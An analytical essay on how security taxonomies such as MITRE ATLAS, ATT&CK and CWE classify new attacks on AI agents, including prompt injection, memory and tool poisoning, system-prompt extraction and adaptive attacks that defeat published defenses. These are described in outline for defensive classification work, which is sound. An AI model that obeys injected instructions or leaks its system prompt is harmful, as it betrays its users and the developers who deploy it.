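- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent and let an attacker control it remotely.

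Security researchers produced all four, so none of them shows criminals at work. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. An entry that applied to only one product would be a poor addition anyway, because it would become useless when people stopped using that product. But most of the names in MITRE's table are general enough to suit any agent with tools and a memory.

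The investigation was fast and left gaps. MITRE lists the defenses for three techniques, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, as "Still Under Investigation". Such gaps can affect programs that use ATLAS. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a tool that builds its rules from ATLAS's pairs of techniques and defenses, and rebuilds them from each new snapshot. A technique with no listed defense forms no pair, so the tool presumably can't use it yet.

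MITRE describes the OpenClaw investigation as the first in a broader series on agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that by spring 2026, the industry project that helped produce the 45 or more new techniques and sub-techniques had also helped add more than 20 case studies and 10 defenses. ATLAS switched from version numbers such as 5.4.0 to dates such as 2026.05 around the time it moved to monthly releases.

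MITRE's release notes give the counts for 2021 and September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* repeats MITRE's figures for November 2025, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives approximate counts for May 2026.

| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE (2021) |
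| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 | CyberDefenders |

MITRE's newer data file, from July 2026, still had 16 tactics. The total number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about 58 in the eight months to May 2026, while the previous 65 had taken more than four years to add. The tactics hardly changed, so agents mainly gave attackers many new ways to pursue existing goals.

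### Labels for entries with little evidence behind them

MITRE has a way to admit techniques early without overstating them. The version that brought in the first agent techniques also gave every technique a maturity level:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
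- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

A technique's level is separate from its identifier, name and scope, so MITRE can raise the level without changing old records if criminals start using a technique that only researchers had demonstrated. Users who care only about proven threats can filter out other techniques on the ATLAS website.

The levels don't record how often a technique is used, so one that a single attacker used once gets the same label as one that attackers use every day. The levels also assume an adversary, as ATLAS itself does. The 2026 test-environment incidents harmed real companies, but no threat actor was involved, so nothing in them could count as "realized". A list that includes accidents would need a different top level, perhaps "has harmed someone outside the test".

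Eticas labels its entries "established" or "emerging" based on how finished the entry is, not how new the risk is. An established entry has a stable definition, links to other frameworks, and a list of the ways in which the risk shows up. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 32 established subcategories and 38 emerging ones. Eticas keeps the emerging ones in an internal copy until they meet the standard. Agentic AI, for example, began as an internal category with seven subcategories. Eticas published it one version later, after trying it out in pilot work and linking it to other frameworks.

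Keeping drafts private means nobody else's records break when a draft fails. But more than half of Eticas's subcategories are hidden from outsiders, who can't criticize them and may invent their own versions. Requiring links to other frameworks can also delay the newest risks, because other frameworks may not cover them yet. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the major AI regulations came before agents. MITRE's approach of publishing early with a visible warning seems better for a list that defenders use every day. Eticas's approach may suit an auditor, who has to defend a grade to a client or regulator.

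Microsoft's labels instead describe a failure's history. A failure is "novel" if it is unique to agents and nobody has observed it in other generative AI systems, and "existing" if it has occurred in other AI systems but matters more in agents. A "novel" label can become false as soon as someone sees the failure elsewhere.

Novelty is also a bad guide to which failures need attention. The first version of Microsoft's list, from April 2025, was largely a forecast. It classed agent impersonation and the manipulation of an agent's workflow as novel failures, and it classed bypassing human approval, poisoning an agent's memory, and prompt injection through outside content as existing ones. Microsoft's red team then spent a year attacking deployed agents. It exploited the human approval bypass most consistently and often saw the other two existing failures as well. A team that had prioritized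 the novel failures would have started with the wrong ones. Microsoft publishes descriptions such as "high frequency" rather than counts, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

That year of testing also provides some of the best evidence on adding entries early. Microsoft says the findings confirmed some of its original predictions, falsified others, and exposed failures it had not foreseen. One is Session Context Contamination, in which an attacker introduces data early in a long session to bias later steps, without any single step looking suspicious. The predictions were useful but needed revision after about a year.

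### Near-duplicates, missing cases and vendors

Adding entries early has drawbacks, and near-duplicates are probably the worst. In its OpenClaw table, MITRE uses the same words to describe the vulnerability behind Drive-by Compromise, LLM Prompt Injection and Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application. *SoK* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, lists both AI Agent Tool Poisoning and AI Agent Context Poisoning among ATLAS's entries, and ATLAS also has AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. Zenity writes that this last entry can include prompt injection. If an agent's tool opens a file containing a hidden instruction and the agent saves the instruction to memory, an analyst could defend at least three codes for the failure.

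The overlap does less harm in ATLAS than it would in a list where each case gets one label, because an ATLAS case study normally cites several techniques in sequence. But the overlap still makes counts per technique unreliable, since two careful analysts may cite different ones. Two of Microsoft's new entries also overlap. Agentic Supply Chain Compromise includes malicious instructions in tool definitions from outside registries, and MCP / Plugin Abuse includes poisoned tool descriptions. The second entry may also become outdated quickly, because its name refers to a specific standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

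Entries without real cases are a smaller problem than they appear from the growth figures. ATLAS had one case study for every 3.6 techniques and sub-techniques in 2021 and one for every three in May 2026, so case studies have grown slightly faster than entries. This ratio is a rough measure, because many case studies are researchers' demonstrations and some entries could still have no case.

Commercial interest is harder to judge. Zenity sells protection against attacks on agents, and it based its contributions on its own catalogue of those attacks. It also tells customers that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming "a procurement signal". A vendor therefore gains when MITRE lists a technique that its product already detects.

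The entries may still be right. Microsoft's red team also found memory poisoning common in deployed agents, and MITRE's analysis of OpenClaw used several of the techniques that Zenity had helped write. But agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same companies help write several of them. Microsoft worked with MITRE on the predecessor of ATLAS in 2020 and contributed to the recent expansion of ATLAS, and Microsoft staff sat on the expert review board for OWASP's list of agent risks.

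Vendors often see new attacks first, so excluding them would be a mistake. MITRE could instead ask anyone who proposes an entry to name the closest existing one and supply a case that fits the new entry but not the existing one. Somebody with no product in that area could then classify the case without seeing the proposer's answer. This would have caught some of the poisoning overlaps, though it would add a few weeks' delay.

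Maintainers who add entries early should also expect to withdraw some. Eticas has retired 25 subcategories and now has 70 active ones. It redirects the old identifiers so that links to them don't break.

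## Absorbing a new attack into an existing category

A maintainer can file a new attack under an existing category instead of adding an entry and perhaps withdrawing it later. Users then get that category's detection methods and fixes on the day the attack appears. This works well if the fixes stop the new attack, but otherwise developers get bad advice under a familiar category name.

MITRE filed prompt injection in CWE under command injection, a weakness that programmers have known how to fix for decades. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since argued that a very similar comparison is misleading.

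### How prompt injection came under command injection

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree with four main levels. The levels differ in how many features of a flaw an entry specifies, such as the behavior at fault, the resource involved or the programming language.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pillar | The most abstract description of a weakness | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
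| Class | One or two features, usually without naming a language or technology | CWE-77, command injection |
| Base | Two or three features, with enough detail for specific methods of detection and prevention | CWE-1427, prompt injection |
| Variant | Three to five features, usually including a particular language or technology | CWE-95, eval injection, in which a program runs outside text as code |

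In command injection, a program builds a command partly from outside text without neutralizing the special elements in that text. Suppose a website inserts a file name typed by a visitor into a command that it runs on its server. On many systems a semicolon separates commands, so a visitor who types a file name, a semicolon and a command to delete files may get the server to run both commands.

Volunteers proposed an entry on prompt injection in March and August 2023, according to *CWE-1427*, a copy of the entry published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. In version 4.15, released in July 2024, MITRE only added prompt injection as an example to an existing entry, CWE-77. By then, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had submitted a proposal for a separate entry. MITRE's AI working group commented on it in September, and MITRE published CWE-1427 in version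 4.16 on November 19, 2024, almost 20 months after the first submission.

The published entry is a compromise between adding a new category and absorbing the attack into an existing one. Prompt injection has its own code, name and scope, but it is a child of command injection (CWE-77), so a count of everything under CWE-77 includes it.

The entry's parent is still CWE-77, according to CIRCL's copy, which includes changes up to version 5.0 (October 28, 2026). Version 4.20 changed the entry's relationships, but probably only by adding it to two new AI categories. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists no relationship changes for the entry or its parent. In version 5.0, MITRE dropped the words "Command Injection" from the parent's official title.

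### What the AI view adds

Version 4.20 introduced no new weaknesses. It added CWE-1448, a view for browsing the 17 existing ones that MITRE considers relevant to AI products. The four that are specific to AI are:

- **CWE-1039:** a system that recognizes images, audio or other complex data mishandles inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- **CWE-1426:** a product doesn't properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy.
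- **CWE-1427:** the entry for prompt injection.
- **CWE-1434:** a product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. MITRE added this one in September 2025.

The last three also appear in the view's other list, which covers general weaknesses common in products without AI. That placement makes little sense for an entry about prompting language models. MITRE expects to update the view often, and it changed the general list again in version 5.0.

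MITRE prohibits people from labeling vulnerabilities with the view or its two categories. Instead, in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, it asks them to consider whether a flaw is unique to AI or is a general flaw that happens to appear in AI software. Even for a flaw unique to AI, MITRE suggests that a high-level pillar or class might apply. In effect, someone who finds no specific entry should absorb the case into a broader one.

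The view also absorbs "Excessive Agency", a risk on OWASP's list, though less noticeably, by including it only as another name for CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges. OWASP gives three causes for this risk: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. CWE-250 fits the permissions well but the autonomy badly, because an agent that deletes a user's email without asking may have exactly the permissions its job requires. The fix in that case is a confirmation step, but a developer who looks up CWE-250 will mostly learn about reducing privileges.

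### The argument that AI is software

In August 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a strong case for absorbing new attacks into existing categories. MITRE cites their article, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, in its AI view. They argue that AI is a type of software, so its developers should follow the same security practices as other software developers, including assigning public identifiers to vulnerabilities and keeping inventories of components. If AI had an entirely separate set of categories, its developers might well assume that the lessons learned from securing other software don't apply to them.

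Lai and Spring say that inputs designed to make a model misclassify something are similar in concept to ordinary failures of input validation, but different in practice.

Some of the real vulnerabilities listed in MITRE's *CWE-1427* support their argument. In a library that uses a language model to write database queries, an attacker could use prompt injection to run any Python code. In a framework for connecting language models to other software, an attacker could make the service fetch data from any web address. MITRE records both as chains, in which CWE-1427 leads to a long-known weakness. The developer can fix the second weakness in the usual way, by isolating the code or restricting the addresses, even if an attacker can still fool the model.

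MITRE also plays down the distinction between control (instructions) and data, which matters most to critics of the analogy. It writes that from CWE's perspective this distinction is "not necessarily as deep" as AI specialists consider it, because most entries describe insecure behavior, whether it came from design, code, configuration or data. That is a reasonable way to maintain a list of weaknesses, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether a fix that depends on separating instructions from data will work.

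### Where the analogy breaks down

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after others had shown that a few words of input could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its instructions. He based the name on SQL injection, an attack on databases, because in both cases a program combines trusted instructions with untrusted text.

A program with an SQL injection flaw pastes what a user types into a database command. A quotation mark in the user's text can end the data early, so the database runs the rest of the text as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

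In December 2025 the NCSC explained why language models have no equivalent, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data. A developer can mark part of the prompt as data, and training can make a model more likely to treat it as data, but neither guarantees this. The NCSC therefore warned that prompt injection may never be completely preventable in the way SQL injection is. Even Cisco, in a blog post that recommends frameworks such as CWE for AI security, writes that control and data are generally not distinct in AI systems.

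MITRE filed prompt injection under command injection rather than SQL injection, which has its own entry, CWE-89. But the NCSC's objection applies to command injection too, because fixes for it also rely on a program that can separate commands from data.

By 2024 many people were using "prompt injection" to include jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety training, for example to get instructions for something dangerous. Willison also objected to this usage, arguing in a March 2024 post that prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt to be combined with untrusted text, while jailbreaking doesn't. People who confuse the two may decide that prompt injection can't hurt them, because they don't care if someone makes their chatbot say something embarrassing. They could then overlook an attack that steals a customer's private email.

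### Whether the parent category's fixes work

A developer who finds prompt injection listed under command injection will naturally try the fixes that stop command injection, but some of those fixes work much better than others against prompt injection.

| Defense | Against command or SQL injection | Against prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send instructions and data separately | Very reliable for SQL when used throughout a program | No reliable equivalent inside a prompt |
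| Accept only input in an expected format | Works for numbers, dates and codes | Works for the same inputs, but not for emails, web pages or bug reports |
| Remove or disarm special characters | Works, though programmers often miss some | Catches fake markers and tags, but misses instructions in ordinary language |
| Limit what the program can do | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage, and is often the best defense available |

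The long-standing advice to validate input works against MITRE's first example in CWE-1427. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker follows the second code with an instruction to write a pirate poem about a parrot. Rejecting anything except "CWE-" followed by digits would stop the attack completely.

But few useful AI products can restrict their input so tightly. Cline's bot had to read bug report titles, which are free text that anyone can write. An instruction in plain English contains no special element to remove, and the words that make it malicious in one title could be harmless in another.

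This makes one of MITRE's recommendations hard to defend. As of version 4.19.1, from January 2026, MITRE recommends sanitizing users' input to exclude "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters" and rates this as highly effective, but rates building prompts that separate the user's text from the developer's as only moderately effective. Yet in the same entry, it explains that attackers can use "plain human language" and that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. If so, sanitizing characters can't be highly effective against the attack in general. The high rating looks like it was carried over from the parent category, although MITRE doesn't explain the rating.

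Defenses built specifically for language models have also done worse than their designers expected. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, though the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models may resist better, but that has to be measured. MITRE recommends running each test several times, because the same prompt can produce different results, and testing again whenever the model changes. Programmers who use parameterized queries to prevent SQL injection have much less need for repeated testing.

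In MITRE's second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, and a user gets the agent to reveal it by asking. MITRE first gives weak advice, to tell the model never to repeat the token, and says this "significantly" mitigates the risk. It then suggests a better fix, keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which works even if the model ignores all its instructions.

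Lai and Spring are therefore largely right, and so is the NCSC. The best defenses against prompt injection come from ordinary software security, as Lai and Spring would expect, but many of them address weaknesses in other parts of CWE, such as unnecessary privileges (CWE-250), missing authorization (CWE-862) and unchecked output (CWE-1426). The mistake is making command injection the parent, because that leads developers to focus on cleaning the input when they should assume that some malicious input will get through.

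The NCSC suggests a better comparison, the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority that they don't have themselves. CWE already covers this in CWE-441, Unintended Proxy or Intermediary. A developer who started there would ask whose request the agent is carrying out and whether that person should have the power to make it. For Cline, those questions would have led to the real problem, that a stranger's bug report could influence a bot with access to the project's automated build system.

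CWE-441 wouldn't suit every case either. In November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that catalogs vulnerabilities, published one in a monitoring product called OpsTree REMS that let a logged-in user make its chat assistant reveal its hidden system prompt. The attack didn't use the assistant's authority to act on another system, so the confused deputy idea adds little. MITRE should probably keep CWE-1427 as one entry, link it to both ideas, and take the defensive advice mainly from CWE-441 and CWE-250.

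### Attackers who use AI

ATT&CK mainly covers attacks on ordinary systems, but attackers now use AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and produce other content. MITRE had to decide whether these uses were new techniques, and in the April 2026 version it mostly absorbed them. It created a Social Engineering technique (T1684) for manipulation through any channel, and made Impersonation and Email Spoofing sub-techniques of it.

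A summary by the security company Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), describes this approach as recording behavior rather than tools, on the grounds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. A fraudulent call to a help desk is therefore classified as Impersonation whether the caller imitates a voice or uses a cloned one.

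The existing category's advice still works well here. A help desk can stop both callers by calling employees back on a known number before resetting a password. Sorting attacks by tool would also become outdated quickly, because an entry for emails written by a language model would soon cover most phishing and give defenders almost no information.

The October 2026 version of MITRE's ATT&CK contains what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The section for corporate systems has only nine more techniques and sub-techniques than in April, so the AI additions are probably few. MITRE maintains ATLAS for attacks on AI systems themselves because, as Cunningham and Dotter put it, traditional models "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI".

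Recording only behavior does lose some information. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic employees, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), applied ATT&CK codes to the activity of attackers who had misused the company's models. The sample was 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the company's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru and colleagues question whether an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous that attacker is. In their view, the software that AI-enabled attackers build around a model to link techniques together is what sets them apart.

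ATT&CK codes don't show whether a person or an AI agent carried out the techniques, or how quickly. A person who works through ten techniques by hand over a month gets the same list of codes as someone whose agent runs all ten in an hour, though the second attack leaves defenders far less time to respond. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models, so it can't show how common such attackers are, but the gap in the codes doesn't depend on the sample.

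MITRE could fill this gap without new techniques by adding a field for how the attacker used AI, much as it added maturity levels to ATLAS. A phishing email would keep its existing code, and analysts interested in AI use could filter on the new field.

### Signs that absorption has failed

Maintainers can easily get absorption wrong without noticing, because every case still has a category and no software breaks. They can watch for three signs of a mistake.

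A maintainer can test whether the parent category's advice fits a new attack by checking whether each of its main fixes would have stopped several recent cases. In the Cline case, removing special characters from bug report titles would probably have achieved nothing, while cutting the bot's access would have helped a lot. A single failure may just mean that the case is unusual. If the highest-rated fix fails on typical cases, either the attack is in the wrong category or the advice needs rewriting.

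**Growing exceptions.** In its notes for people using CWE-1427, MITRE lists three situations that might need a different entry: sensitive information accidentally put into a prompt, prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, and jailbreaking. Willison would agree about jailbreaking, but the exception for third-party sources is much harder to justify because it could exclude indirect prompt injection, including the Cline attack. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE warns about malicious text from outside sources such as Wikipedia, which suggests that such cases belong in CWE-1427. MITRE also doesn't say which entry to use instead.

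The wording of these exceptions is the same in version 4.19.1 and in CIRCL's later copy, so they have at least stopped growing. But two careful readers could disagree about whether the entry covers one of the most dangerous forms of prompt injection.

Coders have already put similar attacks in different categories. In February 2025, a vulnerability in the software development platform GitLab let an attacker steal the contents of a private issue, and CIRCL's *CWE-1427* lists it. In April 2025, a vulnerability in the messaging platform Mattermost let a user steal data through prompt injection in an AI plugin, but CIRCL's *CWE-1426* lists it among failures to check a model's output. As of version 4.17, MITRE's *CWE-1426* discouraged using that entry for real vulnerabilities.

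The Mattermost label is still defensible. According to its description, the vulnerability came from a failure to restrict which domains the model could contact, and a developer would fix that failure. Whoever assigned the label seems to have classified the flaw that was easiest to repair, while GitLab's label describes how the attacker got in. Both approaches are sensible, but anyone who measures prompt injection by counting records labeled CWE-1427 will miss the Mattermost vulnerability.

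A third coder, the vulnerability database VulDB, avoided the choice by using two labels. In November 2026, it published a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a program that loads documents for a language model, under both CWE-1427 and CWE-349. CWE-349 covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. It describes indirect prompt injection quite well and could be the alternative not named in MITRE's notes.

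By mid-November 2026, CIRCL had linked only 29 vulnerability records to CWE-1427, although OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications. Some of the missing cases are probably under other codes, and others never received a public record. To measure how often coders disagree, MITRE would have to give the same cases to several people and compare their answers, since a handful of examples isn't enough.

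If they disagreed often, MITRE could move CWE-1427 to a different parent without changing its code or relabeling any vulnerabilities. Only the totals for the parent categories would change. Version 5.0 also allows a smaller correction. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), maintainers can now record that two entries overlap, and add a note to any link between entries explaining how the two differ. MITRE could use these features to connect CWE-1427 with CWE-349 and CWE-441, and to add a note to its link with command injection warning developers that the main fixes for command injection don't apply to CWE-1427.

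## Splitting a category that has grown too broad

A category that keeps absorbing new cases can end up grouping cases that have little in common. This happened to ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic. In version 19, released on April 28, 2026, MITRE split it into Stealth, for hiding from a defender's tools, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or corrupting them. MITRE kept both in version 20, released in October.

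### Why the old category grew

MITRE defined Defense Evasion as techniques for avoiding detection throughout an intrusion, such as disabling security software and disguising data. The definition also included techniques from other tactics if they had the "added benefit of subverting defenses". Many techniques have that benefit, so the definition did little to limit the category's growth. Access Token Manipulation, for example, lets an intruder act as another user on a Windows machine. It is mainly a way to gain privileges, but it qualified because it also gets around access controls.

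Cat Self, who leads ATT&CK's work on macOS and Linux, explained MITRE's plan to break up the tactic in an October 2025 conference talk. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that the tactic then had over 45 techniques, and that MITRE considered it "too big" and a "dumping ground". Self also argued that it didn't qualify as a tactic, because attackers evade defenses throughout an attack as a means to other goals.

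Neither argument is a strong reason for this particular split. MITRE could have made each part just as short by dividing the list in half alphabetically. Attackers also try to stay hidden throughout an attack, so Stealth has the same flaw that Self found in Defense Evasion.

A better reason is that defenders have to respond to the two kinds of behavior differently. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains how. When an intruder hides, the defender's tools still record what happens, but the events look normal, so an analyst has to investigate and connect several of them before the attack becomes visible. When an intruder disables a tool, there may be no event to look at, so the defender has to notice that an expected signal has stopped, then isolate the machine at once and check whether the tool still works.

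D3 sells software for handling security alerts and advertises it in the same post, so it has an interest in making the change seem important. But the distinction is sound, because a security program can't report that an intruder has shut it down if it is no longer running.

### What MITRE moved, merged and revoked

MITRE published a crosswalk for the split. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with industry partners, publishes a detailed comparison of the two versions. Its *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists 17 revoked techniques and sub-techniques, all with named replacements.

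| Revoked entries | Number | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques, Disable or Modify Tools and Indicator Blocking | 3 | A single technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |
| The other sub-techniques of Impair Defenses | 10 | Ten entries with new codes, all in Defense Impairment |
| Two sub-techniques for clearing system logs | 2 | Two sub-techniques of T1685 |
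| Impersonation and Email Spoofing | 2 | Two sub-techniques of Social Engineering (T1684), in Stealth |

Most techniques kept their codes when they moved. MITRE released Defense Impairment with 18 techniques, 12 of which kept their existing codes, and 38 sub-techniques, 29 of which did. Of the other 15 entries, 13 replaced revoked ones and only two were additions: Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) and a sub-technique for the Windows firewall (T1686.003). A smaller group of techniques moved to other tactics, such as Execution and Privilege Escalation.

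Many of the revocations came from the way ATT&CK builds its codes. A sub-technique's code contains its parent's code, so when MITRE retired T1562, all of its sub-techniques needed new codes too. Disabling a system firewall was T1562.004 and is now T1686, although the behavior is the same. CWE avoids this problem because its numbers don't contain the parent's number, and new taxonomies should do the same.

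Converting the old records automatically can also misclassify them. In the changelog, the tactic on all 17 revoked entries changes from Defense Evasion to Stealth, even for entries about disabling firewalls and logs. A program that reads the tactic from the revoked entry would therefore classify disabling a firewall as Stealth. It should follow the link to the replacement entry and read the tactic there.

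MITRE created *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) on April 14, 2026, and recoded older examples under it, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. It could do this because it keeps a written description of what the intruders did in each case, whereas a company's stored alerts often contain much less detail.

Self compared making all these changes in one release to ripping off a Band-Aid. Users have to review their rules only once, but when a company's count for a tactic changes, it is harder to tell whether the split, a merger or one of the smaller moves caused it. MITRE gave about six months' notice and published a map of its proposals, which is much better than releasing the finished version without warning.

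### Where hiding ends and disabling begins

MITRE sorts the techniques by the adversary's intent, which is difficult because defenders mostly see the adversary's actions. For example, MITRE still describes clearing Windows event logs as a way "to hide the activity of an intrusion", but it put the entry under Defense Impairment. Classifying it as hiding would also make sense, since clearing a log both conceals the intruder's activity and impairs a defense.

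MITRE had trouble deciding where some techniques belonged. According to D3's account of the October talk, MITRE planned to move most of Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure to Stealth, and to put Debugger Evasion with the techniques that impair defenses. By release, the cloud technique and all five of its sub-techniques were in Defense Impairment, but Debugger Evasion was not. MITRE had also proposed deleting Modify Registry, because a review of 269 examples found that intruders nearly always changed the Windows registry as a step toward some other goal. MITRE kept the technique, which is now in Defense Impairment.

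It is reasonable to change a draft in response to comments or second thoughts. But if the people who wrote the definitions could put a technique on either side of the split, other analysts will probably classify it inconsistently.

MITRE allows for some of this overlap by listing certain techniques under both tactics. Because the same alert could appear under both Stealth and Defense Impairment, companies should count each alert with either label once instead of adding the two totals.

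MITRE also split the technique for exploiting a software flaw to get past a defense. It renamed T1211 from Exploitation for Defense Evasion to Exploitation for Stealth and created T1687 for exploits that break a defense. Like TA0005, T1211 now has a narrower meaning, so someone has to review every rule that uses it and decide which of the two techniques the rule belongs to.

### What reusing TA0005 did to stored alerts

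Stealth kept Defense Evasion's code, TA0005, which is why Elastic issued its dashboard warning, and Defense Impairment got a new code, TA0112. Suppose a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month. Sixty involve hiding, 30 involve disabling defenses, and 10 involve techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics. Once the company updates its rules, its chart for TA0005 will drop from 100 to 60, even though the attackers are doing the same things as before.

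Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together to cover both kinds of alert. In this example, that brings the total back to 90, but the remaining ten alerts are still missing. To correct the series properly, the company would have to classify a sample of cases under both versions.

An alert's meaning depends on when somebody updated the rule that produced it, so cutting the chart at April 28 and treating everything after that date as new doesn't work. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to update their own by hand, so for weeks two alerts from the same afternoon could have the same code but different meanings.

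The tactic's name solves most of this problem. Elastic stores the name in a separate field, so older alerts have "Defense Evasion" next to TA0005 and newer ones have "Stealth", and a customer can search by name to separate them. This works only because MITRE changed the name when it narrowed the scope. In a spreadsheet with only codes, older and newer records look identical. If a maintainer insists on reusing a code, the name has to change with the scope.

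### What retiring the code would have broken

MITRE could have retired TA0005 and given both new tactics new codes. It has retired tactics before, and the page for one of them, *Priority Definition Direction*, has a deprecation warning, a pointer to the replacement and a link to the original content. A reader who finds the old tactic in a report can still look up what the writer meant.

Neither choice would have spared users all the trouble:

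| What depends on the code | If Stealth reuses TA0005 | If MITRE retires TA0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' own detection rules | Customers have to review them | Customers have to review them |
| Charts that filter on TA0005 | They keep running but mix two meanings | They fall to zero as customers update their rules |
| Automatic responses that TA0005 triggers | They continue for hiding and stop for disabled defenses | They stop for both |
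| Links in old reports | They lead to a narrower category than the writer meant | They lead to the old definition, with a warning |

Reusing the code doesn't spare users from reviewing their existing rules. Elastic flags for review every rule that uses the old Defense Evasion tactic, even though TA0005 is still a valid code. Customers also can't keep assigning the old category, because Elastic's rule editor no longer offers ATT&CK version 18 or earlier.

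The best argument for reusing an ID is that retiring it can disable automatic responses, which is dangerous. Some companies have a playbook, a set of actions their software takes when it gets a certain kind of alert. If MITRE had retired TA0005, a playbook that isolates a machine after any TA0005 alert would have stopped working altogether.

But reuse causes a similar failure that is harder to notice, because the playbook still isolates machines when an intruder hides. It no longer reacts when an intruder disables a security tool, since those alerts now have the code TA0112. D3 recommends immediate containment in that situation. A company that relies on Elastic's rules could lose this protection without changing anything, because Elastic updates them automatically.

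Reusing a code also doesn't help people who copied the name instead. AWS's *Impair Defenses*, a page in a catalog for users of Amazon's cloud services, gives T1562's tactic only by name, as "Defense Evasion". With *Defense Impairment*, MITRE adopted the new tactic in D3FEND, its catalog of defenses, and the code TA0112 had no earlier meaning that could cause confusion.

I think that on balance retiring TA0005 would have been safer,

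 because people notice a chart that drops to zero much sooner than one that has changed its meaning. MITRE could have reduced the danger to playbooks with a transition period in which software accepted the old code but flagged it. Reuse makes more sense when one successor inherits nearly all of the old category, and Stealth didn't.

### How the 2020 reform kept a parent

MITRE had already done a much larger reorganization with less damage to old counts. ATT&CK had grown to 266 techniques, some very broad and others very narrow. In July 2020, MITRE (2020) added a second level and rearranged them into 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. The total rose to 428 entries, but the top-level list became 41% shorter. Users had been able to try most of the new structure in a test version since March.

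MITRE added sub-techniques to Brute Force, its category for attempts to get in by finding out passwords. They cover guessing passwords, cracking stolen ones, and trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Old records under Brute Force remained correct, though less specific than new ones could be. Analysts can get a total by counting each case under Brute Force or any of its sub-techniques once, and they can still choose Brute Force itself when they can't tell which method an intruder used.

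For some techniques, the sub-technique counts don't add up to the old count. Process Injection, in which an intruder runs code inside another program, got 11 sub-techniques. Eight came from the old technique, but the other three, including Process Hollowing, had been separate techniques. Adding up all 11 therefore gives a higher number than the old entry would have for the same attacks. An analyst can correct for this by leaving those three out, because MITRE's release notes list the origin of each new sub-technique. Other maintainers should publish the same information, since it takes one line per entry.

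As part of the reform, MITRE also split an entry called Component Object Model and Distributed COM, which combined two ways of making Windows programs work together, one on a single machine and the other across a network. MITRE deprecated the combined entry along with its code, created a separate sub-technique for each method, and reassigned its own examples. It could have done much the same with TA0005.

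A parent category's totals stay comparable over time only if its subcategories stay under it. MITRE created Impair Defenses in the 2020 reform to group similar behaviors, then revoked it less than six years later. It also placed the clearing of Windows event logs under Indicator Removal on Host in 2020, then moved it to T1685 in 2026. A company that tracks the total for Indicator Removal will see a drop even if its attackers behave as before.

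ATT&CK has no level above tactics, so MITRE couldn't simply keep a parent for Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic's combined search is a makeshift substitute. MITRE could have created an official group by keeping TA0005 for everything in the old Defense Evasion, giving both new tactics their own codes, and barring the use of TA0005 for new cases. CWE already has views and categories that work this way, but vendors would have had to change their software to support the group.

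### When to split an entry

A maintainer who suspects that an entry is too broad can divide its cases into two groups and compare how people detect each group, how they respond to it, and who is responsible for it. If the response differs, the groups probably need separate entries. If only the detection method or the person responsible differs, sub-entries under a shared parent are usually better. If all three are the same, splitting the entry just gives people more codes to learn.

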